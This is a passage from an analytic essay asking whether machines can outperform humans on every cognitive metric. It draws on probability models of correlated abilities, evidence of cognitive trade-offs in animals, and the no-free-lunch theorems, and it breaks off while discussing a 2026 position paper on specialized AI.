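The simplest model gives every pair of metrics the same correlation *r*. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026) builds equally correlated scores from a shared part and separate parts. Adding a lead to each score gives

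lead on metric *i* = *m* + √*r* × *U* + √(1 − *r*) × *V*ᵢ,

where *U* is a random number common to all the metrics, each metric has its own *V*ᵢ, and all of these are independent standard normal draws.

Correlation between metrics greatly raises the machine's chance of winning on all of them, even if it has no average lead. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) shows that for a large number of metrics *d* with correlation *r*, this chance falls roughly as *d*^(1 − 1/*r*), instead of halving with each new metric. When *r* is 1/2, the chance is exactly 1/(*d* + 1), because the machine wins everywhere if the draw shared by all the metrics is larger than *d* other draws from the same distribution, and each of the *d* + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. For ten metrics the chance is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 under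 independence.

To include a lead, one works out the chance of winning everywhere for each value of *U* and averages the results:

P(machine dominates person) = average over *U* of Φ((*m* + √*r* × *U*) / √(1 − *r*))^*d*.

With a lead of 1.5, ten metrics and a correlation of 1/2, the chance of winning on every metric is about 69%, compared with 50% under independence and 93% under perfect correlation. At a correlation of 1/2, an even chance requires a smaller lead than under independence: about 1.08 for ten metrics, 1.77 for 100 and 2.29 for 1,000.

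Negative correlation lowers the chance that a machine wins on every metric, but ten metrics can't all be strongly opposed to each other. If recall goes up when planning goes down, and planning goes up when spatial reasoning goes down, then recall and spatial reasoning tend to go up together. The lowest correlation that all pairs of ten metrics can share is −1/9. At that value every design has the same total score, so a gain on one metric is offset by losses on others. A machine with no lead then can't win on every metric, but one with a lead of 1.5 still has about a 45% chance of doing so.

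### Designing instead of drawing

These calculations treat a machine as a single random draw, but engineers can test a machine, find the metrics on which it loses and work on those. Suppose a team makes changes at random, and each new score has an even chance of beating the person's. If every attempt changes all ten scores, the team needs 1,024 attempts on average to win on all ten. If it can keep the winning scores and retry only the others in each round, it needs fewer than five rounds on average. For 1,000 metrics, the averages are about 10^301 attempts and about 11 rounds.

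The team can do this only because the metrics are independent, so work on planning leaves recall unchanged. Suppose instead that every repair had a 10% chance of spoiling each of the other nine scores. The final repair would then leave all nine intact only 39% of the time. Even weak side effects can matter a great deal when there are many metrics. With 999 other scores and a 1% chance of spoiling each, the chance that the final repair would leave them all intact is about 1 in 23,000.

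If abilities vary independently, a machine may take a long time to beat humans on every metric, because the last one may be much harder than the rest. But the machine does not have to give up any earlier gains to pass humans on that metric.

### How effort grows with breadth

Even if abilities vary independently, some may still be hard to build. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong describes a simple model of why broad ability might take too much effort. He imagines three intelligences (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Each combination of scores takes a certain amount of effort to build, and he sets its power equal to the product of the three scores, because a being that was very weak on one scale would lose to a more general one.

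This formula favors balance, but Armstrong then supposes that three particular combinations take equal effort:

- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

A designer who wants power should then build the specialist. The specialist still doesn't dominate a person at (10, 10, 10), because it scores lower on two of the three scales. Armstrong's model is about which machine is most worth building, and he concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

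If effort were the sum of the scores, the three combinations would take 30, 45 and 110 units, so they would not be equally hard to build. With 110 units, a designer could instead build about (37, 37, 37), which has almost 20 times the power of (100, 5, 5) and dominates the person.

Armstrong's numbers are nevertheless compatible with independence. Suppose the effort for each intelligence depends only on its own score, and a score of 5 takes 1 unit of effort, 10 takes 1.5, 20 takes 1.75 and 100 takes 2.5. All three combinations then take 4.5 units. Specializing gives more power for the same effort because progress gets easier as a score rises, perhaps because, as Armstrong suggests, an AI can improve itself more easily in a narrow domain. But (100, 100, 100) would take only 7.5 units. With two-thirds more effort than the specialist requires, a designer would get 400 times the specialist's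 power and a machine that beats the person on everything.

Armstrong avoids this result with two assumptions about coupling. One is that raising the spatial intelligence of a social mind might upset a delicate balance in its "social brain". The other is that different intelligences are hard to network together, so that combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5). If the two intelligences were independent, the combination would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Under Armstrong's assumption the power is 2,205, less than either specialist has alone. He says this is not impossible but gives no evidence for it.

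His readers disagreed about whether it is plausible. One argued that building a general mind and letting it specialize is probably not a poor strategy, because humans can specialize in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, that evolution never produced specialists for. The reply was that most animal intelligence is extremely specialized, and that a minimum of understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot. Another reader noted that a proven method exists for combining the predictions of several algorithms, but it applies to algorithms that answer the same question. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's would still have to decide how much time to spend on charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, even with a good predictor for each.

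A third reader suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which would produce specialized modules as needed. Designers would build this module once and use it for many abilities, so total effort would grow more slowly than if they built each ability separately.

To see how much this matters, suppose that beating a person on one metric alone takes 10 units of effort. The total for many metrics depends on how the efforts combine:

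| Metrics | 6 of the 10 units are shared by all metrics | Efforts add up | 1 extra unit for each pair of metrics | Each added metric makes all the work 10% harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 100 | 145 | 236 |
| 100 | 406 | 1,000 | 5,950 | 12.5 million |
| 1,000 | 4,006 | 10,000 | 509,500 | about 2 × 10^45 |

An extra charge for each pair of abilities makes a machine with 1,000 abilities about 50 times as expensive as under simple addition, which might delay it for a long time. The last column comes close to what Kelly's argument requires. Every combination of abilities remains possible in principle, but nobody could ever afford the broadest ones. Ten abilities cost only 2.4 times as much there as under addition, so experience with narrow systems might give little warning of the steep rise.

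### Where the model could mislead

The required leads were calculated using a normal distribution, in which very bad scores are rare. Real profiles may have more of them. If scores follow the logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails, the lead needed for an even chance with 1,000 metrics is 4.01 standard deviations instead of 3.20. With ten metrics it is 1.45, slightly less than before. For long lists of metrics, the result depends mainly on how often a machine does extremely badly, which is hard to estimate from its typical performance.

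The number of metrics depends on how people divide up tasks. Someone could split recall into four metrics: memory for names, faces, routes and prices. If a machine's scores on the four rise and fall together, the split makes beating humans on every metric only slightly harder, and treating the four as independent would overstate how large a lead the machine needs. But there is no natural place to stop dividing. If recognizing one's own cousins by their walk counts as a metric, humans will keep a lead on some metric for a very long time, though that lead would be weak evidence about intelligence.

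Machines may also be unable to improve on some metrics, for instance if Kelly is right that very human-like thought requires human-like tissue. Suppose 2% of metrics are like this. A list of ten randomly chosen metrics then has an 82% chance of including none of these, but a list of 100 has only a 13% chance. Raising the machine's average score would not improve these chances.

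## How natural selection makes mental abilities trade off

Kelly and Hoel both draw on evolution to argue that abilities compete, and biologists have theory and experiments suggesting that animals give up something for better minds. Whether the same limit applies to machines depends on what the animals give up. A machine need not share a tradeoff between learning and lifespan or number of offspring, but it might share one between learning and another mental ability.

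### One score for the whole animal

Natural selection acts on an organism's fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Every trait that affects reproduction contributes to that one number. A gene that improves recall and weakens the immune system therefore spreads or disappears according to the sum of its effects. When the effects are small, one can simply add them:

change in fitness = Σ (effect of trait on reproduction × change in trait).

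Suppose that each point of recall or planning adds 1% to an animal's expected offspring, and each extra unit of food it needs takes away 2%. Five mutations appear:

| Mutation | Recall | Planning | Food needed | Fitness | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2% | Spreads to every animal |
| B | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2% | Spreads to every animal |
| C | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Can linger |
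| D | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Can linger |
| E | +2 | +2 | +3 | −2% | Disappears |

After many generations every animal has A and B, so these mutations no longer explain any differences between animals, but C and D still do. A biologist who studies the population then will find that each gene for better recall either worsens planning or requires more food, although A once improved both abilities without requiring more food.

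A designer of machines would be most interested in E. It improves both abilities, and it disappears only because the animal can't find three more units of food. Tooby similarly argues that natural selection tested the programs in a brain as bundles, and kept the bundles that guided behavior in ways that produced descendants.

The argument describes a tendency that has exceptions. A new mutation starts in one animal, which may die young for unrelated reasons, so a mutation that gives a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of becoming established. If it does, it takes about 1,000 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, or about 25,000 years for humans. Some improvements without drawbacks have therefore vanished by bad luck, and others may still be spreading. Harmful mutations also keep arising, and selection takes time to remove them, so an animal that carries fewer of them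 could be better at both recall and planning without a hidden drawback.

Establishing that cognition has costs requires measuring them, because animals could also fall short of the optimum if the right mutation never occurred. The review *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* makes the common inference that cognition must have costs, since not all animals respond optimally to their surroundings. The same review describes grasshoppers whose better learners grew faster, so the benefits of cognition can be large.

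### Budgets inside and outside the brain

Trade-offs are common in living things. Macmillan's *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs*, part of a biology textbook, explains that a female can produce several small offspring or a few large ones, but not many large ones. In mouse-ear cress, a small plant, selection for earlier flowering also reduces seed production, because some genes affect more than one trait.

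The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400. If a 10% larger brain used 10% more energy, its owner would need another 40 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana. Most people today could easily eat that much more. An animal that often goes hungry would have to find the extra food every day, even when food is scarcest.

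Brains also take time to build. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* describes the brain as a slow-growing tissue that needs a lot of resources and trades off with other tissues. A young animal that takes longer to finish growing spends longer at risk of dying before it reproduces.

Skull size is a third limit. A brain with 10% more volume needs a skull only about 3% larger in each direction, but even that may be too much at birth. If the skull can't grow, a larger region for one mental ability leaves less room for the rest, so abilities could compete directly for space. They could also compete for energy, but an animal could avoid this by freeing up energy for its brain through a smaller gut or fewer young.

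### Flies and wasps bred for learning

Breeding experiments can show which of these an animal gives up. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations of flies for 51 generations under conditions that rewarded learning. Flies could lay eggs on two foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Those that still avoided that food several hours later, when the quinine was gone, left more offspring. By about the 15th generation, the flies had become markedly better at learning which food to avoid. They both learned faster and remembered better, so two mental abilities had improved together.

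*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that the larvae of flies bred to learn better competed less well than larvae from control populations. Crossing the separate populations within each group did not remove the difference, so inbreeding did not explain it. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they had any use for their ability to learn.

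Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, tested for a trade-off between learning and lifespan in flies bred for one or the other. Flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter than controls. In separate populations bred for long life, young flies learned almost 40% less well, although this gap disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both cases, it is less likely to reflect an unrelated defect in one set of populations.

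But a study of parasitoid wasps, *What are the costs of learning?*, found almost no disadvantage to learning fast. Wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as wasps from control lines, were as large, stored as much fat and had as many offspring, and the phases of their memory had not changed. The only sign of a disadvantage appeared when the researchers stopped selecting for learning. The ability then declined toward its old level faster than in lines where they had only weakened the selection, which is what a small disadvantage would produce. However, the wasps lived in comfortable laboratory conditions. If fast learning uses extra energy, the disadvantage might be larger for a wasp that has to search for food.

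### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, selected guppies directly for brain size. They started three separate breeding stocks from the descendants of wild fish, with 75 breeding pairs in each. From each stock they bred one line for large brains relative to body length and one for small brains. After two generations, the brains of the large-brained fish were 9% bigger than those of the small-brained fish.

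Large-brained females did better at learning to tell two symbols from four. National Geographic reports that the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer offspring. Kotrschal had doubted that the brain and the gut trade off, and called the smaller guts his biggest surprise.

The evidence on cognition is mixed. Large-brained males showed no advantage on the symbol task, but they were faster to learn a maze that led to a female (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*). The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the original experiment showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But brain size did not predict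 learning strategies when researchers gave 96 seventh-generation females a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*).

Brain size also changed quickly, which *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes as a sign that the genetic variation existed before the experiment began. Selection in the wild had not spread the genes for larger brains to every guppy, as we would expect if larger brains harmed wild guppies about as much as they helped them.

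The losses in the flies and guppies were mostly physical: lifespan, larval competitiveness, gut size and number of young. Where the experimenters compared two mental abilities, they found little conflict. The flies improved in both learning speed and memory, and the wasps learned faster with no detectable change in memory. Nobody tested these animals on a long list of abilities, so the experiments may have missed some conflicts. But the smaller guts of larger-brained guppies are no reason to expect that a machine with better recall must be worse at planning.

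### How a trade-off can hide

Comparisons between species give less consistent results than breeding experiments. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a richer diet let our ancestors' guts shrink, freeing energy for larger brains. The guppy results fit this hypothesis, but a large series of dissections led by Karin Isler found no connection between the size of a mammal's brain and that of its other organs, though species with big brains stored less fat. Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals, which may meet their brains' energy needs in other ways.

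Another possible explanation comes from a model that Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published in 1986, which separates how much of a resource an animal acquires from how the animal allocates it. Similarly, households with high incomes tend to have a bigger house and a better car, although any household that spends more on its house has less left for a car.

Let *R* be the amount of the resource that an individual acquires, and *a* the fraction that goes to the first of two traits:

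trait 1 = *aR*, trait 2 = (1 − *a*)*R*.

The two traits add up to *R*, so an individual with a given *R* loses a point in one trait for every point it gains in the other.

Now compare individuals. Suppose *R* and *a* vary independently of each other, and *a* averages 1/2. Let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of *R*, and *s* the standard deviation of *a*. The average of *a*² is then 1/4 + *s*², so the average of *a*(1 − *a*) is 1/4 − *s*². The average of *R*² is *μ*² + *σ*². Since *a* and *R* are independent, the average product of the two traits is

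(1/4 − *s*²)(*μ*² + *σ*²).

Each trait averages *μ*/2. Subtracting the product of these averages, *μ*²/4, gives the covariance, which is positive if the traits tend to rise together across individuals:

covariance = *σ*²/4 − *s*²(*μ*² + *σ*²).

The first term grows as individuals differ more in how much they acquire. The second grows as they differ more in how they divide it. Writing CV for the coefficient of variation of *R*, which is *σ*/*μ*, the covariance is positive when

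CV² / (1 + CV²) > 4*s*².

If the standard deviation of *a* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.04:

| CV of the resource | CV² / (1 + CV²) | Correlation between the traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | +0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | +0.67 |

Every individual in every row faces the same point-for-point trade-off. The rows differ only in the spread of resources among individuals, and this difference alone turns a strong negative correlation into a strong positive one. For example, an individual with 130 units who gives 40% to the first trait has (52, 78), which is higher on both traits than the (35, 35) of an individual who divides 70 units equally.

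Species that find more food could likewise have both larger brains and larger guts, which would hide a trade-off each animal faces. Breeding experiments reduce this problem because researchers give all the lines the same food and water temperature, so the fish differ less in the resources they can get.

However, the model does not imply that there is a hidden trade-off behind every positive correlation. Traits that share no resource can also be positively correlated, for example because some animals carry fewer harmful mutations than others.

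### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The best-known claim that two mental abilities traded off in our own evolution began with a chimpanzee called Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, then tested how well the animals remembered where the numerals had been.

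In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest time left no chance to look around the screen. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries. The researchers tested Ayumu, who was the best of the young chimpanzees, his mother Ai and nine university students.

The students and Ai did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. Ai scored below the students' average, while Ayumu did significantly better than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds. The paper concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans.

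To explain the difference, Matsuzawa suggested in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* that a chimpanzee needs to see at a glance where the ripe figs are and where the high-ranking males are sitting. He speculated that humans had given up this kind of memory in exchange for higher functions such as language. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan call a version of his idea the semantic link hypothesis.

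But the chimpanzees had more practice than the students. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one session, and Ayumu had also spent years on easier versions of the task. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins retracts his own blog post that had repeated the claim, and quotes the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson on the difference in practice. When experimenters let people practice, two matched Ayumu's accuracy and two others substantially outperformed him. Matsuzawa was unimpressed that scientists had trained to beat a chimpanzee, and said "Really, I cannot believe this," according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014).

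His irritation is understandable, and Ayumu's performance is still remarkable, but a fair comparison has to let both sides practice. With practice, people do at least as well as Ayumu, so humans have no deficit that a trade-off would need to explain. This also removes the best evidence for Stuart Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do.

Even a real deficit in humans would have been weak evidence that memory and language compete. The timed test included only one young chimpanzee. Humans and chimpanzees have also evolved separately for millions of years and differ in many ways. If people were worse at the task, they might have lost an ability they no longer needed, without gaining anything in return. To show that the two abilities compete, someone would have to find that improving one harms the other in the same brain.

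### Trade-offs inside the human mind

Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* (2011) describes two kinds of trade-off that could limit attempts to enhance human cognition, including attempts that use drugs.

Some trade-offs occur within a single task. Performance often follows an inverted U, in which both too little and too much of something do harm. Stimulants that sharpen attention tend to help people whose attention is poor, but can make others perform worse. A person can also be too focused. A driver who concentrates entirely on the car ahead may miss a child at the side of the road.

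Other trade-offs occur between tasks, when improving one ability harms another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria spent years studying a man who remembered almost everything. The man's vivid, detailed memories often made it hard for him to follow the general meaning of a passage.

We would expect both patterns if selection has already used up most of the easy improvements. A drug usually changes one part of a system and leaves the others as they were. If the parts were well matched, changing one will probably do harm. Similarly, a car given a much more powerful engine but left with its old brakes may be worse than it was before. We can learn little from that car about one with new brakes as well, and just as little from drug experiments about minds in which many parts differ at once.

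The inverted U also depends on the task. The level of attention that kept a hunter-gatherer alive might be too low for proofreading, since a proofreader doesn't have to watch for predators. People who take stimulants for such work may be trading away vigilance they don't need.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes Hoel as picturing aspects of cognition as sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers others, and as citing savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with others. The post argues against this that abilities correlate positively in most people and that savant-like imbalances occur only at the extremes. The model of acquisition and allocation weakens this argument.

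The post's other answer is better, which is that some savants, including people who acquired their skill after an injury, seem to have lost little or nothing in return. Such people would be hard to explain if the imbalance followed from the nature of thinking. They fit more easily with the idea that the human brain is on a local peak, where small changes make it worse and most large ones cause serious damage, but a rare large one can improve it. Whether these savants lost nothing is uncertain unless their other abilities were tested thoroughly.

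### Whether the limits on brains are limits on machines

The post accepts Kelly's maxim that nobody can optimize everything, but denies that humans are close to the limits a machine would face. It gives several reasons why brains stopped where they did.

Some of these are the budgets already described. Larger brains need more energy and produce more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Others come from the physical properties of neurons. Smaller and more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, presumably because signals have less far to go. But the channels in a neuron's membrane sometimes open at random, and human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which this would make them misfire too often.

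A larger brain also has longer connections. A signal that moves at 10 meters per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimeters of tissue. Doubling the brain's width doubles the delay, unless the axons that carry the signals get thicker, which takes up more room. The post cites findings that the connections associated with higher intelligence use especially large amounts of resources because they join distant areas. An animal whose brain grew past some size would think too slowly to survive in the wild.

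Social life may have shifted selection away from intelligence and toward likability, because humans survive in groups and a likable person can benefit from other people's intelligence without doing the thinking. The post argues that some of our biases exist because they helped people get along, even though they made reasoning less accurate. This is plausible but hard to measure. The post also acknowledges that social skill correlates with general intelligence, and that many theories attribute human intelligence largely to social competition.

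A machine could also avoid using resources on things that only an organism needs. Suppose a brain has 160 units of capacity and uses 60 to run a body, 50 for recall and 50 for planning. A machine with the same capacity, no better design and no body could put 80 units into each ability and beat the person at both. The post doesn't estimate how much of a real brain's capacity could be freed this way, and parts of the brain that control movement may also be useful for thinking.

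Whether a machine would refute Kelly's prediction depends on which abilities it gives up. Nobody counts controlling body temperature as an intellectual achievement, so a machine loses nothing in the comparison by lacking it. But smell, balance and charm belong to what Kelly calls "all we do", so a machine that sacrificed them would fail his test. The post counts only skills for predicting and influencing the world, so its argument is stronger against the view that machines can't become dangerous than against the view that no machine will beat us at everything.

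Its answer to Hoel's superorganism has the same limitation. Tardigrades are hardier than humans, but humans could clear them from a square kilometer if they wanted to, and not the reverse. As in Russell's comparison with chimpanzees, humans have power over tardigrades without beating them on every metric.

Speed would help with more of the list. The post borrows Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence, which thinks no better than a clever person but many times faster. If the whole mind ran ten times faster, its scores would rise on every metric that depends on how much thinking it can do in a given time, and no ability would have to get worse for another to improve. It would gain less on tasks where time is not the obstacle, such as judging a wine or solving a problem that a clever person could not solve in a lifetime.

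### When an evolved design can be improved

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) offer a more systematic way to decide such cases. Writing about medical enhancements for people, they begin by asking why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer.

The trade-offs may have changed. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that needed an extra 40 kilocalories a day was a real danger to them, but it would not be to most people now. Surgeons can also deliver a baby whose head is too large for its mother's pelvis. A machine is much less constrained still, because it can take its energy from a power station and its size is not limited by childbirth.

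Selection may also have favored different traits from the ones we value. It favors traits that lead to more descendants, whereas an employer, a patient or the designer of an AI system may care about accurate reasoning. For example, mutation E in the earlier table improves recall and planning but lowers fitness. Flies that learn well but die young might likewise suit an experimenter who doesn't care how many eggs they lay.

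The third answer is that evolution could not produce the design. Evolution works with living tissue and mostly by small steps, each of which has to compete with what came before. It can't replace axons with metal wires, and it can't easily pass through a worse design on the way to a better one. Engineers can abandon a design and start again, or combine parts from several designs.

The challenge is useful because some proposals fail it. Suppose someone suggests a drug that improves memory by raising the level of a chemical that the body could easily make more of. If better memory would have helped our ancestors as much as it helps us, and nothing prevented them from evolving it, we should suspect that the drug has a side effect. The challenge has less force against machines, because all three answers are usually available. But those answers show only that improvement is possible, not how large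 it would be, and a machine might improve on the brain in many respects and still fall short in a few.

### Efficient brains and the next constraint

A defender of Kelly can point out that brains are efficient. A brain uses 400 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts, while a single processor of the kind that runs large AI models can draw several hundred. The post concedes that brains have had strong advantages over supercomputers even on many fairly simple tasks, mostly because so many neurons work in parallel. If evolution has gotten this much from 20 watts, humans may be close to the frontier for minds that use that much power.

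Machines don't have to stay on that frontier. A supply of 20 megawatts could power a million brains. With that supply, a machine a thousand times less energy-efficient than a brain would still have the equivalent of a thousand brains, if its designers could turn the extra power into ability. Efficiency also varies from task to task. A person who takes a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, while a calculator chip needs less than a millionth of a joule. The brain is more efficient at particular kinds of work, such as seeing and moving, and this could keep machines behind or make them expensive for longer in those areas.

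Another objection is that lifting one constraint may reveal the next. Selection wouldn't favor a wider pelvis for a brain that the body can't feed, or a larger energy supply for a brain whose signals would arrive too late, so several limits may lie close together. Suppose energy limits some ability to 50, skull size to 55 and signal delay to 60. An unlimited food supply would then raise the ability only to 55. The drugs that Hills and Hertwig discuss may disappoint people for the same reason.

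In the same example, escaping just the first two limits on every metric would be enough for a machine to beat the person at (50, 50), because it would score 60 on each. Changing the material removes several biological limits at once but also adds new ones, and how high those are depends on the machine.

Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. A reader of the post gave the example of sorting, where any method that compares items two at a time needs at least roughly *N* log *N* comparisons for *N* items. Putting 1,000 cards in order takes about 10,000 comparisons. A person who makes one each second needs nearly three hours, while an ordinary computer under the same limit needs less than a thousandth of a second.

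## Whether machines have trade-offs of their own

The limit on sorting applies to every mind, but it doesn't imply a trade-off between abilities. The no free lunch theorems, which Hoel's looser principle is named after, seem to imply one for any method of solving problems, human or machine.

### The theorem and a case with eight problems

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a searcher who wants to find the best item in a finite set, such as the shortest of many possible delivery routes. A problem is a function *f* that gives each item, or point, one of finitely many values. The searcher looks at points one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the values seen so far to choose the next.

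Take any two search methods *a* and *b*, any number of looks *m*, and any sequence *s* of *m* values. The theorem states that

Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over all possible functions *f*, and P is the probability that the method sees exactly the sequence *s* in its first *m* looks. If a method involves no chance, P is 1 for the functions on which it sees *s* and 0 for the rest, so each sum just counts functions. Any score that depends only on the values seen must then have the same average for both methods.

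This is easy to check with three points, A, B and C, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which give eight functions. The table shows the values that three methods find for each function. The third method checks B first, then A if the value at B is 1 or C if it is 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A | B first, then depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 100 | 010 |
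| 010 | 010 | 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

Every column contains the same eight sequences, each exactly once. This holds for any method, as the sequence 0, 1, 1 illustrates. The method always starts at the same point, so that point must have the value 0. After seeing a 0, the method always goes to the same second point, which must have the value 1. The third point must then have the value 1 too. All three values are now fixed, so exactly one function produces the sequence. If the method looks at only two points, the third can be either 0 or 1, so two functions produce each pair of values.

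If the aim is to find a 1, every method therefore succeeds on the first look for four of the functions, on the second for two, and on the third for one. The remaining function has no 1.

These averages are also very poor. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of looks needed to find one of *n* solutions among *N* points as (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), when the solutions are equally likely to be anywhere. With one solution among a million points, any method needs about 500,000 looks on average.

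A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Suppose a program is given the values at A and B and must predict the value at C. Two of the eight functions fit those values, one with a 0 at C and one with a 1. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction has an even chance of being right.

### Why the theorem does not protect humans

A person looking for the shortest route is also using a search method. Averaged over all possible functions, the person does exactly as well as a machine or someone who picks routes at random. This average doesn't show that machines can't be better than humans at solving problems, because by the same reasoning humans couldn't be better than random guessing. People do far better than that at the problems they actually have, so those problems can't be an even mixture of all possible ones.

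Suppose that only two of the eight functions, 001 and 011, ever come up. A person who searches in the order A, B, C finds a 1 on the third look in 001 and on the second look in 011. A machine that searches in the order C, B, A finds a 1 on the first look in both, so it beats the person on both. The person would beat the machine by the same margins on 100 and 110, but those functions never come up.

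The theorem's condition is easy to break. Igel and Toussaint explain that the averages over a smaller set of equally likely functions are guaranteed to be equal only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The set containing 001 and 011 is not closed because it lacks 100 and 110. By their formula, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points are closed under permutation, and with four points, only 31 of 65,535 are.

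Real problems usually fail this condition because neighboring points tend to have similar values. Two delivery routes that differ by one turn have similar lengths, and two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing. If values can't jump by the largest possible amount between neighboring points, shuffling the values will produce functions that break this limit.

Wolpert and Macready anticipated this reply and warned that it is incomplete. Structure in the world doesn't by itself justify any particular method, because the method has to match the structure. A searcher who starts at A does badly on 001 and 011 even though those problems have plenty of structure. Wolpert and Macready also showed that all methods tie again when averaged over every possible distribution of problems, instead of every problem.

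That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to prove by mathematics alone that a learning method will work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, connects it with David Hume's doubts about reasoning from past experience. But the difficulty is no greater for machines than for people, whose brains also rely on regularities picked up through evolution and experience. Wolpert adds that the theorems are not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that anyone who did so would be certain in advance that the world is irregular.

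Even when every possible problem is counted, a machine need not lose badly on any of them. Wolpert and Macready note that one method may beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose by a little on many. For example, a machine could win by 100 points on each of ten problems and lose by a thousandth of a point on each of a million others, and its total gains would equal its total losses.

The theorem also compares methods only after the same number of looks, regardless of how long each look takes. If there are two possible values and all functions are equally likely, the chance of having found a 1 after *m* looks is 1 − (1/2)^*m*, which is about 97% after five looks and 99.9% after ten. A machine that gets ten looks in the time a person needs for five is therefore ahead even on the average over every possible problem. So the theorem doesn't show that a machine that gets more looks must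 lose to a human at anything.

### Why one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as part of a broader case for specialized machines. One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own.

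The paper begins with humans, whom many definitions of AGI treat as the model of a general mind. The authors consider two reasons for this. The first is that an educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects, reason abstractly and understand what he or she sees. The authors answer that people evolved to be good at these skills because survival depended on them, which is why walking seems easy and chess seems hard, although chess is much easier for computers. The second reason is that humanity as a whole can train someone for almost any task. The authors respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. He is good at chess for a human, but programs running on ordinary computers can easily beat him. The authors think people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved for and poorly outside it.

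The authors next consider a system with a fixed amount of energy, which it can put into a few tasks or spread across many. If the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero. They therefore expect a system that concentrates on a few tasks to beat one that tries to learn everything. They see the same pattern in ecology, where a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and in markets, where customers abandon products that are too expensive or not accurate enough for the job.

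Tasks can also interfere with each other inside a model. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce its errors. Two tasks may require opposite adjustments to the same parameter. Training on one task can then make the model worse at another, which is called negative transfer.

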